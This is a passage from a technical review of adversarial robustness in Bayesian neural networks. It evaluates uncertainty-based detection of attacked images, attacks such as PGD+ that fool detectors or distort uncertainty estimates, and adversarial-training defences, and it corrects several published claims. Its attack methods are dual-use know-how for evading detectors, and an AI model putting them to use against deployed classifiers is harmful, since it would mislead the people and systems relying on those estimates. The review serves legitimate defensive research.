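|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 5 | 56.3% | 0.557 | 0.426 |
| Iterative, 5 | 90.0% | 0.728 | 0.071 |
| Momentum, 5 | 91.7% | 0.657 | 0.048 |
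| FGSM, 10 | 54.7% | 0.529 | 0.480 |
| Iterative, 10 | 91.7% | 0.708 | 0.069 |
| Momentum, 10 | 90.7% | 0.661 | 0.053 |

*Detection of attacks on the dropout network, from Smith and Gal.*

Total uncertainty was far worse than guessing at detecting attacked photographs, with an AUC of 0.071, because the network was more confident about them than about natural ones. Rejecting the most confident predictions instead would have given an AUC of 0.929, but an attacker could defeat that rule too by stopping the attack when the network's confidence reached an ordinary level.

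Epistemic uncertainty detected adversarial inputs better than guessing, and Smith and Gal took this as evidence that it can help to identify them. They did not claim that dropout alone is a convincing defence, and they expected better approximations of the posterior to work better. On this dataset, all six attacks changed more labels with dropout on than off, for example 90.0% against 75.7% for the iterative attack at radius 5. These figures are evidence against Smith and Gal's statement that their results show dropout networks to be harder to attack than deterministic ones.

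Feng and colleagues found three faults in the code. The first involved batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread. At test time, the network should use fixed averages of these from training, but the code left the layers in training mode, so the mean and spread were calculated from the current batch of photographs. Because the code also evaluated clean, noisy and attacked photographs separately, the detector could respond to the type of batch rather than to the individual photograph.

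The second fault was that, after adding noise to the photographs, the code clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, although the images were on a scale of 0 to 255. This removed most of the information and made the noisy photographs very similar to one another, and their epistemic uncertainty was very low. They were labelled as unattacked, so accepting them counted as correct for the detector. The third fault was the same double softmax as in the code for the 2020 robustness figures.

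The clipping error alone could account for the best result. If half of the unattacked photographs were noisy, and all of these had lower epistemic uncertainty than every attacked photograph, an overall AUC of 0.728 would imply an AUC of only 0.456 for telling attacked photographs from clean ones, slightly worse than guessing.

After Feng and colleagues corrected the faults, they found no evidence that uncertainty detected adversarial inputs. Rejecting the most uncertain photographs did not raise accuracy on the rest, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. They plotted accuracy against the share of photographs rejected but did not recompute the AUC, so there is no corrected value to compare with the 0.728.

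They also tried stronger attacks. When they used 40 steps of PGD, the detector rejected more clean photographs than attacked ones, although the gradients shrank somewhat during the attack. To get around the shrinking gradients, they first attacked the network with dropout off, then took 40 steps to reduce the uncertainty with dropout on. This combination lowered the accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector.

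### Average selective accuracy and PGD+

Feng and colleagues tested their own BNNs on a set of images that was half clean and half attacked. They rejected the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99% of the images, measured the accuracy on the rest each time, and averaged the results to get what they call average selective accuracy. This measure is higher when a detector ranks attacked images as more uncertain than clean ones, and it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

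If every clean image gets the right label and every attacked image the wrong one, accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, raising accuracy to 100% once half the images are rejected, while the worst detector rejects the clean images first and lowers it to 0%. Feng and colleagues put the average accuracy at 87.5% for a perfect detector, 50% for a random one and 12.5% for the worst.

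The first and last of these figures assume that the accuracy changes in a straight line. In fact, with a perfect detector, the accuracy at rejection rate $r$ is $0.5/(1 - r)$ up to $r = 0.5$, which is a curve. The limits are therefore

$$\frac{1 + \ln 2}{2} \approx 84.7\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1 - \ln 2}{2} \approx 15.3\%.$$

The correction is small, but it means the lowest scores are closer to the worst possible result than they seem. A score can exceed 84.7% if some attacked images keep the right label.

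Ordinary PGD is designed only to change the label. PGD+ adds a second stage aimed at the detector. It first takes 40 steps away from the label the BNN originally predicted, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true label. It then takes 40 more steps that lower the total uncertainty, staying within the allowed radius of the original image. Feng and colleagues found this more effective than either 80 steps against accuracy alone or 80 steps against a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

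| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, mean-field VI | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, FSVI | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| FashionMNIST, mean-field VI | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
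| FashionMNIST, FSVI | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, mean-field VI | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, FSVI | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

*Average selective accuracy at the customary radii, from Feng and colleagues. The detector uses total uncertainty.*

The FGSM column alone would support the optimistic conclusion that Rawat and colleagues drew in 2017. Under PGD, all the approximate methods score below 40%, so the detector is more likely to reject clean images than attacked ones, even though PGD does not take the uncertainty into account. The second stage of PGD+ makes a large difference on MNIST for mean-field VI and FSVI, where PGD alone leaves some uncertainty. It has little effect on CIFAR-10, because PGD has already made the networks confident in the wrong labels.

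On MNIST, HMC scores 60.2% under PGD+, which is better than random rejection and almost a third of the way from random to perfect. On FashionMNIST it scores 41.3%, which is worse than random but far from the minimum. Feng and colleagues summarise the table as showing that all methods fail and come quite close to the worst possible score. That is fair for FSVI, which scores between 17.5% and 24.2%, but not for HMC on MNIST. They acknowledge in their discussion that the approximate methods were less robust than HMC on this measure.

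The HMC network also made less extreme mistakes. Its average loss on the accepted MNIST images under PGD+ was 4.45, compared with more than 10 for each of the other methods. A loss of 4.45 corresponds to a probability of about 1% for the true class, and a loss of 10 to less than 0.01%.

The exact posterior cannot yet be credited with this advantage. Feng and colleagues give no selective accuracy for deterministic networks, which can also reject inputs by total uncertainty, so we cannot tell how much of the 60.2% is due to the Bayesian treatment. The score is also an upper limit, because an attack designed for the HMC network might lower it. PGD fools the HMC network on nearly every MNIST image, so a detector this weak is of little practical use.

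### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, robust detection and robust classification are equivalent up to a factor of two in the perturbation radius, although many researchers have treated detection as easier. The result covers any detector, Bayesian or not.

A detector is robust on an image $x$ at radius $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or rejects. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects. If the detector accepts a possibly attacked input $\hat{x}$, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches for any input within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that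 input.

Suppose that the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. Whatever accepted input $x'$ the search finds satisfies

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so the detector labels it correctly. The new classifier is therefore robust at radius $\epsilon/2$ on every image where the detector was robust at $\epsilon$. The argument mirrors a fact about error-correcting codes, that a code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

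Most of the computation goes into the search, which for a neural network means solving a non-convex optimisation problem for every rejected input, with no guarantee of finding an answer in a reasonable time. With a BNN, each candidate also requires predictions from many posterior samples. Tramèr does not propose using the classifier, but constructing it needs no further training data, and the evidence he cites suggests that a shortage of data, not computing power, limits robust classifiers. A strong detection claim should therefore be as surprising as the classification claim it implies.

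For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 would yield a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier at the time reached about 79%, and only with adversarial training. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Later attacks broke many of these detectors.

Feinman and colleagues' detector was one of the 14. Tramèr estimated its claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 43% or more at a Euclidean radius of 2.7, while the best classifier had 36% at half that radius. The implied improvement is modest, so the check alone would not have settled whether the claim was true. Carlini and Wagner's attack is stronger evidence against the detector, because it fooled the uncertainty part with an average distortion of only 1.1.

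The reduction does not prove that detection is impossible, and it gives less reason to doubt detection on MNIST. A detector that worked at radius 0.3 would imply that a robust classifier exists at 0.15, and adversarial training had already produced classifiers with 94% robust accuracy at the larger radius of 0.25. It would still be surprising for a BNN to match them without training on any attacked images.

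## Attacks aimed at the uncertainty estimate

To get a wrong label past an uncertainty-based detector, an attacker has to change the label and keep the uncertainty low. Other attacks target only the uncertainty. If people or software act on a BNN's confidence, a false value can do damage even when the label is right.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni et al., 2023) distinguishes two attacks on the uncertainty estimate. An overconfidence attack lowers the reported uncertainty, so the system accepts inputs it should have passed to a person. An underconfidence attack raises it, so the system refuses inputs it could have handled. In medical imaging, for example, doctors might then have to recheck every scan by hand. Both attacks also work on deterministic classifiers, whose class probabilities express confidence too. A BNN also estimates epistemic uncertainty,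 which is often the reason for using one.

### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

Semantic-shift detection means rejecting inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. Feng and colleagues tested it on sets that were half ordinary test images and half images from another dataset. They paired MNIST with FashionMNIST, with each serving in turn as the unfamiliar dataset, and CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers. Any label for an unfamiliar image counts as wrong. The attack altered only the unfamiliar images, using gradient steps that lowered the model's total uncertainty about them.

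Making a BNN confident about an unfamiliar image is easier than getting a misclassified digit past a detector, because the attacker doesn't have to change the predicted class first. An unfamiliar image has no correct class, so the attacker can raise the probability of whichever class the BNN already predicts.

| Dataset and method | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 83.9% | 61.0% | 47.2% |
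| MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9% | 55.2% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, mean-field VI | 83.9% | 48.2% | 18.0% |
| MNIST, FSVI | 84.1% | 60.0% | 15.5% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 77.6% | 61.9% | 45.1% |
| FashionMNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 77.1% | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| FashionMNIST, mean-field VI | 75.3% | 46.5% | 16.8% |
| FashionMNIST, FSVI | 76.8% | 28.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 77.5% | 75.3% | 15.3% |
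| CIFAR-10, mean-field VI | 79.2% | 73.0% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, FSVI | 80.5% | 78.2% | 15.2% |

*Average selective accuracy for semantic-shift detection, from Feng and colleagues.*

Without an attack, the MNIST scores are close to the maximum of about 84.7%. Under PGD, HMC's score falls slightly below the 50% expected from random rejection. On CIFAR-10, all three methods end up at about 15.3%, the lowest possible score, which means that those BNNs were more certain about practically every altered house number than about practically every genuine CIFAR-10 photograph.

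FGSM hardly affected the CIFAR-10 detectors. HMC again did best under PGD, but as in the detection test, there is no deterministic network to compare it with.

Ledda and colleagues had already run a similar test on Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of five networks, although Feng and colleagues present their attack as the first of its kind on BNNs. The earlier test used 600 images from CIFAR-10 and 900 from CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs in other classes. As the radius grew towards 8/255, the detectors began to reject CIFAR-10 images before the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images. The most effective attack raised the average probability of the class that the model already predicted. Its objective, like that of Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector, did not include the variance between samples, but it generally reduced that variance more than attacking the variance directly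 did.

### Moving an expected value towards a target

These attacks push uncertainty as far as it will go. Arce and colleagues let the attacker choose a destination instead. Let $g(x', y)$ be any quantity that depends on the altered input $x'$ and the outcome $y$, such as a price or a profit, and let $\mu(x')$ be its average over the BNN's predictions. Given a target $G^*$, their first algorithm minimises $\|\mu(x') - G^*\|^2$, whose gradient is

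$$2\,\big(\mu(x') - G^*\big)^\top \nabla \mu(x'), \qquad \nabla \mu(x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla g(x', y) + g(x', y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x', w)\big].$$

The last term is there because changing the input also changes which outcomes are likely.

The gradient is a product of two expectations, so the algorithm estimates each from its own set of posterior samples. Using the same samples for both would bias the result. For example, if both factors were the average of the same ten draws from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their product would average 0.1 instead of the 0 that independent draws give. Each gradient step ends with a projection, as in PGD.

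For linear regression, the best attack can be calculated exactly and compared with an algorithm's result. If $m$ is the posterior mean of the weights, the predicted mean is $m \cdot x$, and a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ can shift it by at most $\epsilon\|m\|_2$. Arce and colleagues found that their algorithm closely matched the exact attack on synthetic data with true weights of −1 and 2. However, their reported distances don't fit the formula. They moved a prediction from −0.5 to the target of 3 with a perturbation of length about 0.3, but with $\|m\|_2 \approx \sqrt{5}$ the required length should be $3.5/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.57$. The experiment may have used different weights from those described.

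On three real datasets, the target was twice the average response. For California house prices, a perturbation of 0.2 reduced the typical distance to the target from 2.27 to 0.36. For buildings' heating needs, even a perturbation of 0.5 reduced it only from 5.96 to 3.52. These results provide little evidence about Bayesian methods in particular, because the posterior mean of a linear regression with a Gaussian prior equals the ordinary ridge regression estimate.

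### Steering the whole predictive distribution

The second algorithm takes a complete target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and minimises its KL divergence from the BNN's prediction. The gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_w[\nabla p(y \mid x', w)]}{\mathbb{E}_w[p(y \mid x', w)]}\right].$$

The ratio causes the difficulty. In the earlier example, two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02 to the true class, and the loss of the average prediction has a derivative of +0.05. If the attacker draws networks at random from these two and estimates the derivative as minus the ratio of the sample averages, the estimate averages −1.19 with one draw, −0.57 with two, −0.12 with four and +0.03 with eight. The one-draw average is the gradient of the average loss.

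Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias entirely. Let $r_M$ be the ratio computed from $M$ sampled networks, and let $M_\ell = 2^\ell M_0$. The exact ratio is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{M_0}] + \sum_{\ell \ge 1} \mathbb{E}\big[r_{M_\ell} - r_{M_{\ell-1}}\big],$$

since all the intermediate terms cancel. At each step, the algorithm picks a level $\ell$ at random with probability $\omega_\ell \propto 2^{-\tau\ell}$, estimates only that term, and divides by $\omega_\ell$ to make up for the terms it skipped. To estimate a difference, it computes the ratio from all $M_\ell$ networks and subtracts the average of the ratios from the two halves of the same sample.

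High levels need many networks, but the algorithm rarely picks those levels. The expected number of networks per draw is finite if $\tau$ exceeds 1, and is about $2.2M_0$ for $\tau = 1.5$. In the two-network example, eight ordinary samples are enough to get the right sign, so the correction matters most when each sample takes a lot of computation or a few unusual networks dominate the ratio.

### Raising the variance of a regression

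Raising uncertainty is hard in a linear regression with plenty of data. With noise variance 1, $N(0,1)$ priors and $n$ training inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the predictive variance at $x$ is about

$$1 + \frac{\|x\|^2}{n + 1}.$$

The attacker can't change the first term, which is noise. To quadruple the variance, the attacker has to move the input to a distance of about 46 from the centre of the data if $n = 700$, and 5.7 if $n = 10$. Arce and colleagues therefore used only ten data points for this attack, and a perturbation of length 1 still did not reach the target.

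An attacker who can alter the training data can also manipulate the uncertainty estimate. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes attacks that delete or duplicate training examples to widen or narrow the posterior for a chosen weight. This changes the stated uncertainty of every later prediction that depends on that weight.

Arce and colleagues also attacked a BNN that predicts white wine quality from 11 measurements. The network has only three hidden units, and they sampled its posterior with a self-tuning form of HMC. In the scenario, a winery misreports its measurements to a rating agency to raise the wine's expected value from 1.4 to 3, and a perturbation of 0.5 was enough to do this. A second attack aimed to double the mean quality and quadruple the variance. With a perturbation of 0.7, it raised the probability of a quality above 7.5 from almost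 zero to more than 0.9.

Sampling is much easier for such a small network than for an image classifier, so this is useful evidence that an accurately sampled posterior does not prevent these attacks. But the perturbations are not small compared with the example wine's 11 measurements, which have a combined Euclidean length of about 0.75. At radius 0.3, the attack also makes one measurement unrealistic by subtracting 0.133 from its starting value of 0.006. If the measurements are scaled to run from 0 to 1, as the values suggest, a simple range check would catch the resulting negative value.

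### Raising and lowering the entropy of images

For classification, Arce and colleagues used VI to train a BNN with two hidden layers of ten units on MNIST, and used notMNIST, a set of images of letters, as unfamiliar inputs. The predictive entropy should be low for digits and high for letters. To raise the entropy with the first algorithm, they let $g$ be the one-hot label, so that $\mu$ is the vector of class probabilities, and set the target to equal probabilities for all ten classes. With the second algorithm, they used the same uniform target for digits, and a target with all its probability on one class for letters.

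With both algorithms, raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering the entropy of letters. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 made the BNN's entropy nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Spread evenly over the image, this perturbation changes each pixel by 0.018, while the usual max-norm radius allows changes of up to 0.3.

The structure of the predictive mean probably explains part of the asymmetry. Low entropy requires almost all the sampled networks to be confident in the same class, whereas high entropy requires only that they disagree. If ten networks are certain of one class and an attack makes three of them certain of another, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.88 bits. Lowering the entropy is harder, but Feng and colleagues showed that attacks can do it at larger radii.

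An attack that raises the entropy can leave most predicted labels correct. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, an entropy attack of Euclidean length 2 reduced an undefended BNN's accuracy on MNIST only from 96% to 89%, while PGD at the same radius reduced it to 6%. Someone who monitored only accuracy might miss the entropy attack, although a system that rejects inputs above a fixed entropy threshold could be refusing many of the digits.

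### Attackers with limited knowledge

Arce and colleagues repeated the wine attack with less information. Before the attack, the BNN's output was 1.6 away from the target value of 3. Not knowing the BNN's architecture made almost no difference at a perturbation of 0.5. The output ended 0.73 from the target when the attacker had a third of the training data, and 0.43 from it when the attacker had only the seven most predictive measurements.

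An attacker who knew only the seven least predictive measurements ended 1.36 from the target, having covered only 15% of the distance, though Arce and colleagues call this reasonably effective. Attacks on the whole distribution had similar results, and only the attacker with the least predictive measurements was much weaker.

In the synthetic regression, secrecy helped the defender more. When the attacker had a different prior and a different dataset from the same source, none of the perturbations they tried raised the variance while keeping the mean. The direction in which the variance grows fastest depends on the particular training points, which may be why attacks based on a substitute dataset failed.

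### Spoiling the ranking without changing a label

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack on how a classifier ranks its predictions by confidence. The attack computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the image, then takes a step that lowers the confidence if the prediction is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If a step would change the predicted label, the attack halves the step and tries again. The network therefore makes the same mistakes as before, but its wrong predictions become the ones it is most confident in.

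The main limitation is that the attacker must know the true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate classifier as a substitute. They also point out that some attackers don't need the true labels. For example, someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every loan approval.

They measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. If a fraction $e$ of the predictions is wrong, a random ranking scores $e$, and the worst ranking, with all the errors first, scores

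$$e + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e(1 - \ln e),$$

where $c$ is the fraction of images accepted.

| Model and confidence measure | No attack | Attack | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, class probability | 0.069 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
| Five ResNet-50s, average probability | 0.064 | 0.523 | 0.559 |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout, entropy | 0.095 | 0.623 | 0.638 |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout, variance | 0.120 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

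*Average error rate among accepted ImageNet images at max-norm radius 0.005, from Galil and El-Yaniv. The last column follows from the formula and each model's error rate.*

All four rankings came close to the worst possible ranking. The variance between dropout samples, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, was no safer than the entropy. For both dropout measures, the strongest attack at this radius switched dropout off and targeted the resulting single network.

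Averaging did help at a smaller radius, 0.0005, where the score was 0.269 for one ResNet-50, 0.155 for an average of five and 0.134 for an average of ten. But that radius is only about an eighth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so rounding the pixel values would erase the perturbation. At 0.005, the score was 0.511 for an average of ten and 0.555 for one network.

The attack was weaker without access to the target network. Galil and El-Yaniv computed perturbations from ten other ResNet-50s and applied them to MobileNetV2 with dropout. At radius 0.05 the score rose to 0.275, about what a random ranking would give.

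### Protecting the estimate

Galil and El-Yaniv saw no significant gain from adversarial training, the obvious defence to try. Their own figures are more favourable at small radii. At a radius of 0.0005, an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.145, better than the ordinary version's 0.291, though at 0.005 the trained network was slightly worse. Their experiment was also a poor test of the defence, because the training method they chose uses adversarial examples mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images.

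A more optimistic view comes from Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. They consider two classes and an attacker who can lower the probability of the true class by a fixed amount $\beta$. If the first class is correct with probability $z$, the network that minimises the attacked loss gives it a probability of

$$z - \beta(2z - 1).$$

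For $z = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.3$ this is 0.68, so adversarial training makes the network less confident, and an attacker who wants very low entropy must move the probability further. But the formula treats the attacker's strength, $\beta$, as fixed. With $\beta = 0.3$, the attacker could still move the probability anywhere between 0.38 and 0.98, which covers nearly the full range of entropy. Protection requires a smaller $\beta$, and the theorem does not prove that training reduces it.

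Ledda and colleagues also attacked 23 publicly available classifiers trained for robustness, and concluded that such training makes uncertainty harder to manipulate. They measured the entropy of deterministic networks. They note that robust models that also estimate epistemic uncertainty are hard to find, because few researchers who work on adversarial training use Bayesian models.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* tests defences for BNNs, including training on attacked inputs. Its selective-prediction test is harder than Feng and colleagues' because the attacker alters both halves of the test set, raising the model's uncertainty on MNIST digits and lowering it on FashionMNIST images. The BNNs are small networks trained with VI, so the test does not show whether the defences would protect the uncertainty estimates of larger networks or of HMC.

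## Adversarial training of Bayesian networks

Adversarial training is the standard defence for ordinary networks. At every step, a program attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images:

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; w).$$

According to Feng and colleagues, only robustness from adversarial training, in which a network is trained on attacked images, has withstood nearly a decade of attacks. Several researchers have trained BNNs this way and reported that the BNNs were more robust than deterministic networks. A fair comparison requires a deterministic network that has also had adversarial training, since that training alone accounts for much of the robustness.

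### How attacked inputs change the posterior

In the earlier model with two weights, $x_2$ was zero in every training input, so the posterior for $w_2$ equalled its prior and the slopes of the sampled networks along $x_2$ cancelled. Suppose an attacker moves each training input by up to 0.3 along $x_2$. The best attack subtracts $0.3|w_2|$ from the margin of every example, whatever the sign of $w_2$. With $w_1$ fixed at 3 and 1,000 training examples at $x_1 = \pm 1$, the log-likelihood falls by about $1{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 0.047 \approx 14$ for each unit of $|w_2|$. This reduces the typical size of $w_2$ from 0.8 to about 0.07.

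Attacked inputs thus constrain the networks in directions that clean inputs leave free. Each sampled network becomes robust in those directions by itself, as it would with weight decay, so averaging adds little robustness. A posterior can still help if several robust networks fit the training data but fail on different perturbations.

### Adv-BNN and its re-evaluation

The method in *Adv-BNN* puts the attack inside the objective of mean-field VI. It maximises

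$$\sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i + \delta_i, w)\big] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big[q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big],$$

with a single perturbation for every image, chosen against the whole distribution $q$. The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, weakens the pull of the prior, which the researchers found too strong for small datasets and large networks.

To first order, the worst loss within the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is the clean loss plus $\epsilon$ times the size of the input gradient, so adversarial training penalises large gradients. But it does so only at the training images, and on CIFAR-10 the gradients at test images remain large. The researchers hoped that random weights would help where this penalty fails to generalise.

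They did not expect a BNN to be robust without adversarial training, and concluded that by itself it has "no defense functionality". Perturbations computed on an ordinary network did about 85% as much damage to the BNN as those computed on the BNN itself. Feng and colleagues credit a 2021 thesis with the first negative result for BNNs, but this result dates from 2018.

With adversarial training, the BNN's reported accuracy under attack was much higher than the deterministic network's. On CIFAR-10, under PGD with radius 0.035 (about 9/255), the BNN had 45.4% accuracy and the deterministic network had 31.1%. At radius 0.07, their accuracies were 18.6% and 10.3%. Their clean accuracies were almost equal, at 79.7% and 80.3%.

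The attack drew one new set of weights at each step, and the researchers expected the noise to cancel over many steps. To check, they ran up to 1,000 steps and saw hardly any change after the first 20. This doesn't show that the noise cancels, because PGD uses only gradient signs and clips the result. For example, the earlier pixel's gradient has the right sign 54% of the time with one sampled network and 84% of the time with 100. If each step is a fifth of the radius and uses one network, the pixel moves back and forth within the allowed range. Its long-run average position is 31% of the way from its original value to the best end for the attacker, however many steps the attack takes. With 100 networks per step, the average is 95% of the way.

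Zimmermann re-tested the published network with averaged gradients and 150 steps. Problems in the released code limited the test to STL-10, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images. He also tuned the deterministic baseline, which raised its accuracy at radius 0.035 from 27.4% in the original paper to 30.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 63.2% to 53.9%.

| STL-10 | Clean | 0.035, one sample | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one sample | 0.07, averaged |
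|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

*Accuracy of adversarially trained networks, from Zimmermann. A deterministic network has only one gradient, so averaging does not apply.*

Under the better attack, the original Adv-BNN lost its advantage at 0.035 and was slightly worse than the deterministic network at 0.07. When training also used averaged gradients, the BNN was ahead again, by 0.6 and 2.6 points. With 8,000 test images, only the 2.6-point difference exceeds sampling error, and Zimmermann notes that the choice of hyperparameters could explain an advantage that small.

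Even these figures may overstate the BNN's robustness. The main text of *Adv-BNN* describes predicting by averaging class probabilities, not by the expected-loss rule in its appendix. The averaged attack therefore still follows the wrong gradient, that of the expected loss rather than that of the averaged prediction's loss.

### Diverse networks and information gain

In *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) attribute Adv-BNN's modest results to its inference method, mean-field VI. This method covers only one of the posterior's many peaks, so the sampled networks are nearly identical and share the same weaknesses. Doan and colleagues call this problem mode collapse.

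They use Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) instead, which trains $n$ complete networks side by side. The update for network $i$ is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[ k(w_j, w_i)\, \nabla L(w_j) - \frac{\gamma}{n} \nabla_{w_j} k(w_j, w_i) \Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $k$ is a squared-exponential kernel that measures how similar two networks' weights are, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term. The first term lowers the loss, and the second pushes the networks apart.

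The other new element is a penalty on the difference in epistemic uncertainty $I$ between a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$:

$$L(x', y) + \lambda\, \big| I(x) - I(x') \big|.$$

Doan and colleagues call $I$ the information gain, because it measures how much one would learn about the weights from the label. They think a robust network should learn the same amount from the original image and the attacked one. If all the networks were identical, $I$ would be zero everywhere and the penalty would do nothing, so the method depends on SVGD to keep them different. The penalty also does not discourage an attack that fools every network in the same way, since $I$ is near zero before and after the attack. Only the ordinary loss on attacked images discourages such attacks.

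The title's claim of a provable bound refers to this inequality:

$$|R' - R| \le 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_c p(c \mid x, w) \log p(c \mid x', w)\Big] - \lambda\,|I(x) - I(x')|\Big)\Big].$$

$R'$ and $R$ are the error rates on attacked and clean images when the predicted label is drawn at random from one sampled network's class probabilities. The proof bounds the difference between the two error rates by the probability that an image's predicted label changes under attack, then applies Jensen's inequality.

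But the inequality already holds with $\lambda = 0$, and any positive $\lambda$ makes the right-hand side larger. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the information-gain term, and only experiments can justify including it. The bound is also loose. If the attack changes nothing and every network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.28. Unlike the bounds used in certified training, this bound holds only for the attacked images used to compute it, so a stronger attack can raise both sides.

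| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | 0.035 | 0.07 | STL-10, clean | 0.035 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 80.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 37.7% | 8.1% | 59.9% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| SVGD only | – | – | – | 63.6% | 36.6% | 19.4% |
| SVGD and information gain | 83.6% | 50.2% | 16.9% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 27.3% |

*Accuracy of adversarially trained networks under PGD with averaged gradients, from Doan and colleagues.*

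The second row gives results for the CIFAR-10 test that Zimmermann could not run. With averaged gradients, Adv-BNN's lead over the deterministic network at 0.035 falls from 14.3 points to 6.6, and at 0.07 Adv-BNN is 2.2 points behind. The STL-10 figures agree well with his. The deterministic row repeats the numbers in *Adv-BNN*, so it does not use Zimmermann's better-tuned baseline.

The full method leads by about 20 points at 0.035 on both datasets. Part of that lead could come from using several complete networks instead of one. The comparison doesn't include an ensemble of adversarially trained deterministic networks, which would have shown how much.

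The individual networks are fragile. When Doan and colleagues attacked one network at radius 0.015, its accuracy fell to 0%, while the others still classified most of the same images correctly. By comparison, a single deterministic network with adversarial training keeps 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that radius. The networks' combined robustness therefore depends on their having different weaknesses. Averaging can exploit this disagreement, which was largely missing from the BNNs whose samples shared their vulnerable directions.

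It also makes the choice of attack more important than usual. Doan and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' losses, which tends to be dominated by networks that are already fooled. If each network is easy to fool by itself, the attack can mostly increase the loss of a few networks that are already wrong, while the others keep the average prediction correct. The 50.2% is an upper limit on robust accuracy, possibly a loose one, and attacking the loss of the average prediction could show how loose it is.

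Their check for gradient masking doesn't rule it out. They ran the Square attack, a random search that needs no gradients, and it left 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.035. Since PGD lowered accuracy more, they concluded that masking was not the reason for the robustness. But Square lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, while PGD lowered it by 33, so Square missed most of the adversarial examples that PGD found. It could easily have missed others that PGD also missed.

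### A learner and an attacker without a joint distribution

Ye and Zhu proposed a different combination in 2018, under the name Bayesian Adversarial Learning. They treat the attacked dataset $\tilde{D}$ as a second unknown beside the weights, and alternate between sampling the two:

$$p(w \mid \tilde{D}) \propto e^{-L(\tilde{D}; w)}\, p(w), \qquad p(\tilde{D} \mid w, D) \propto e^{+L(\tilde{D}; w) - a\, c(\tilde{D}, D)}.$$

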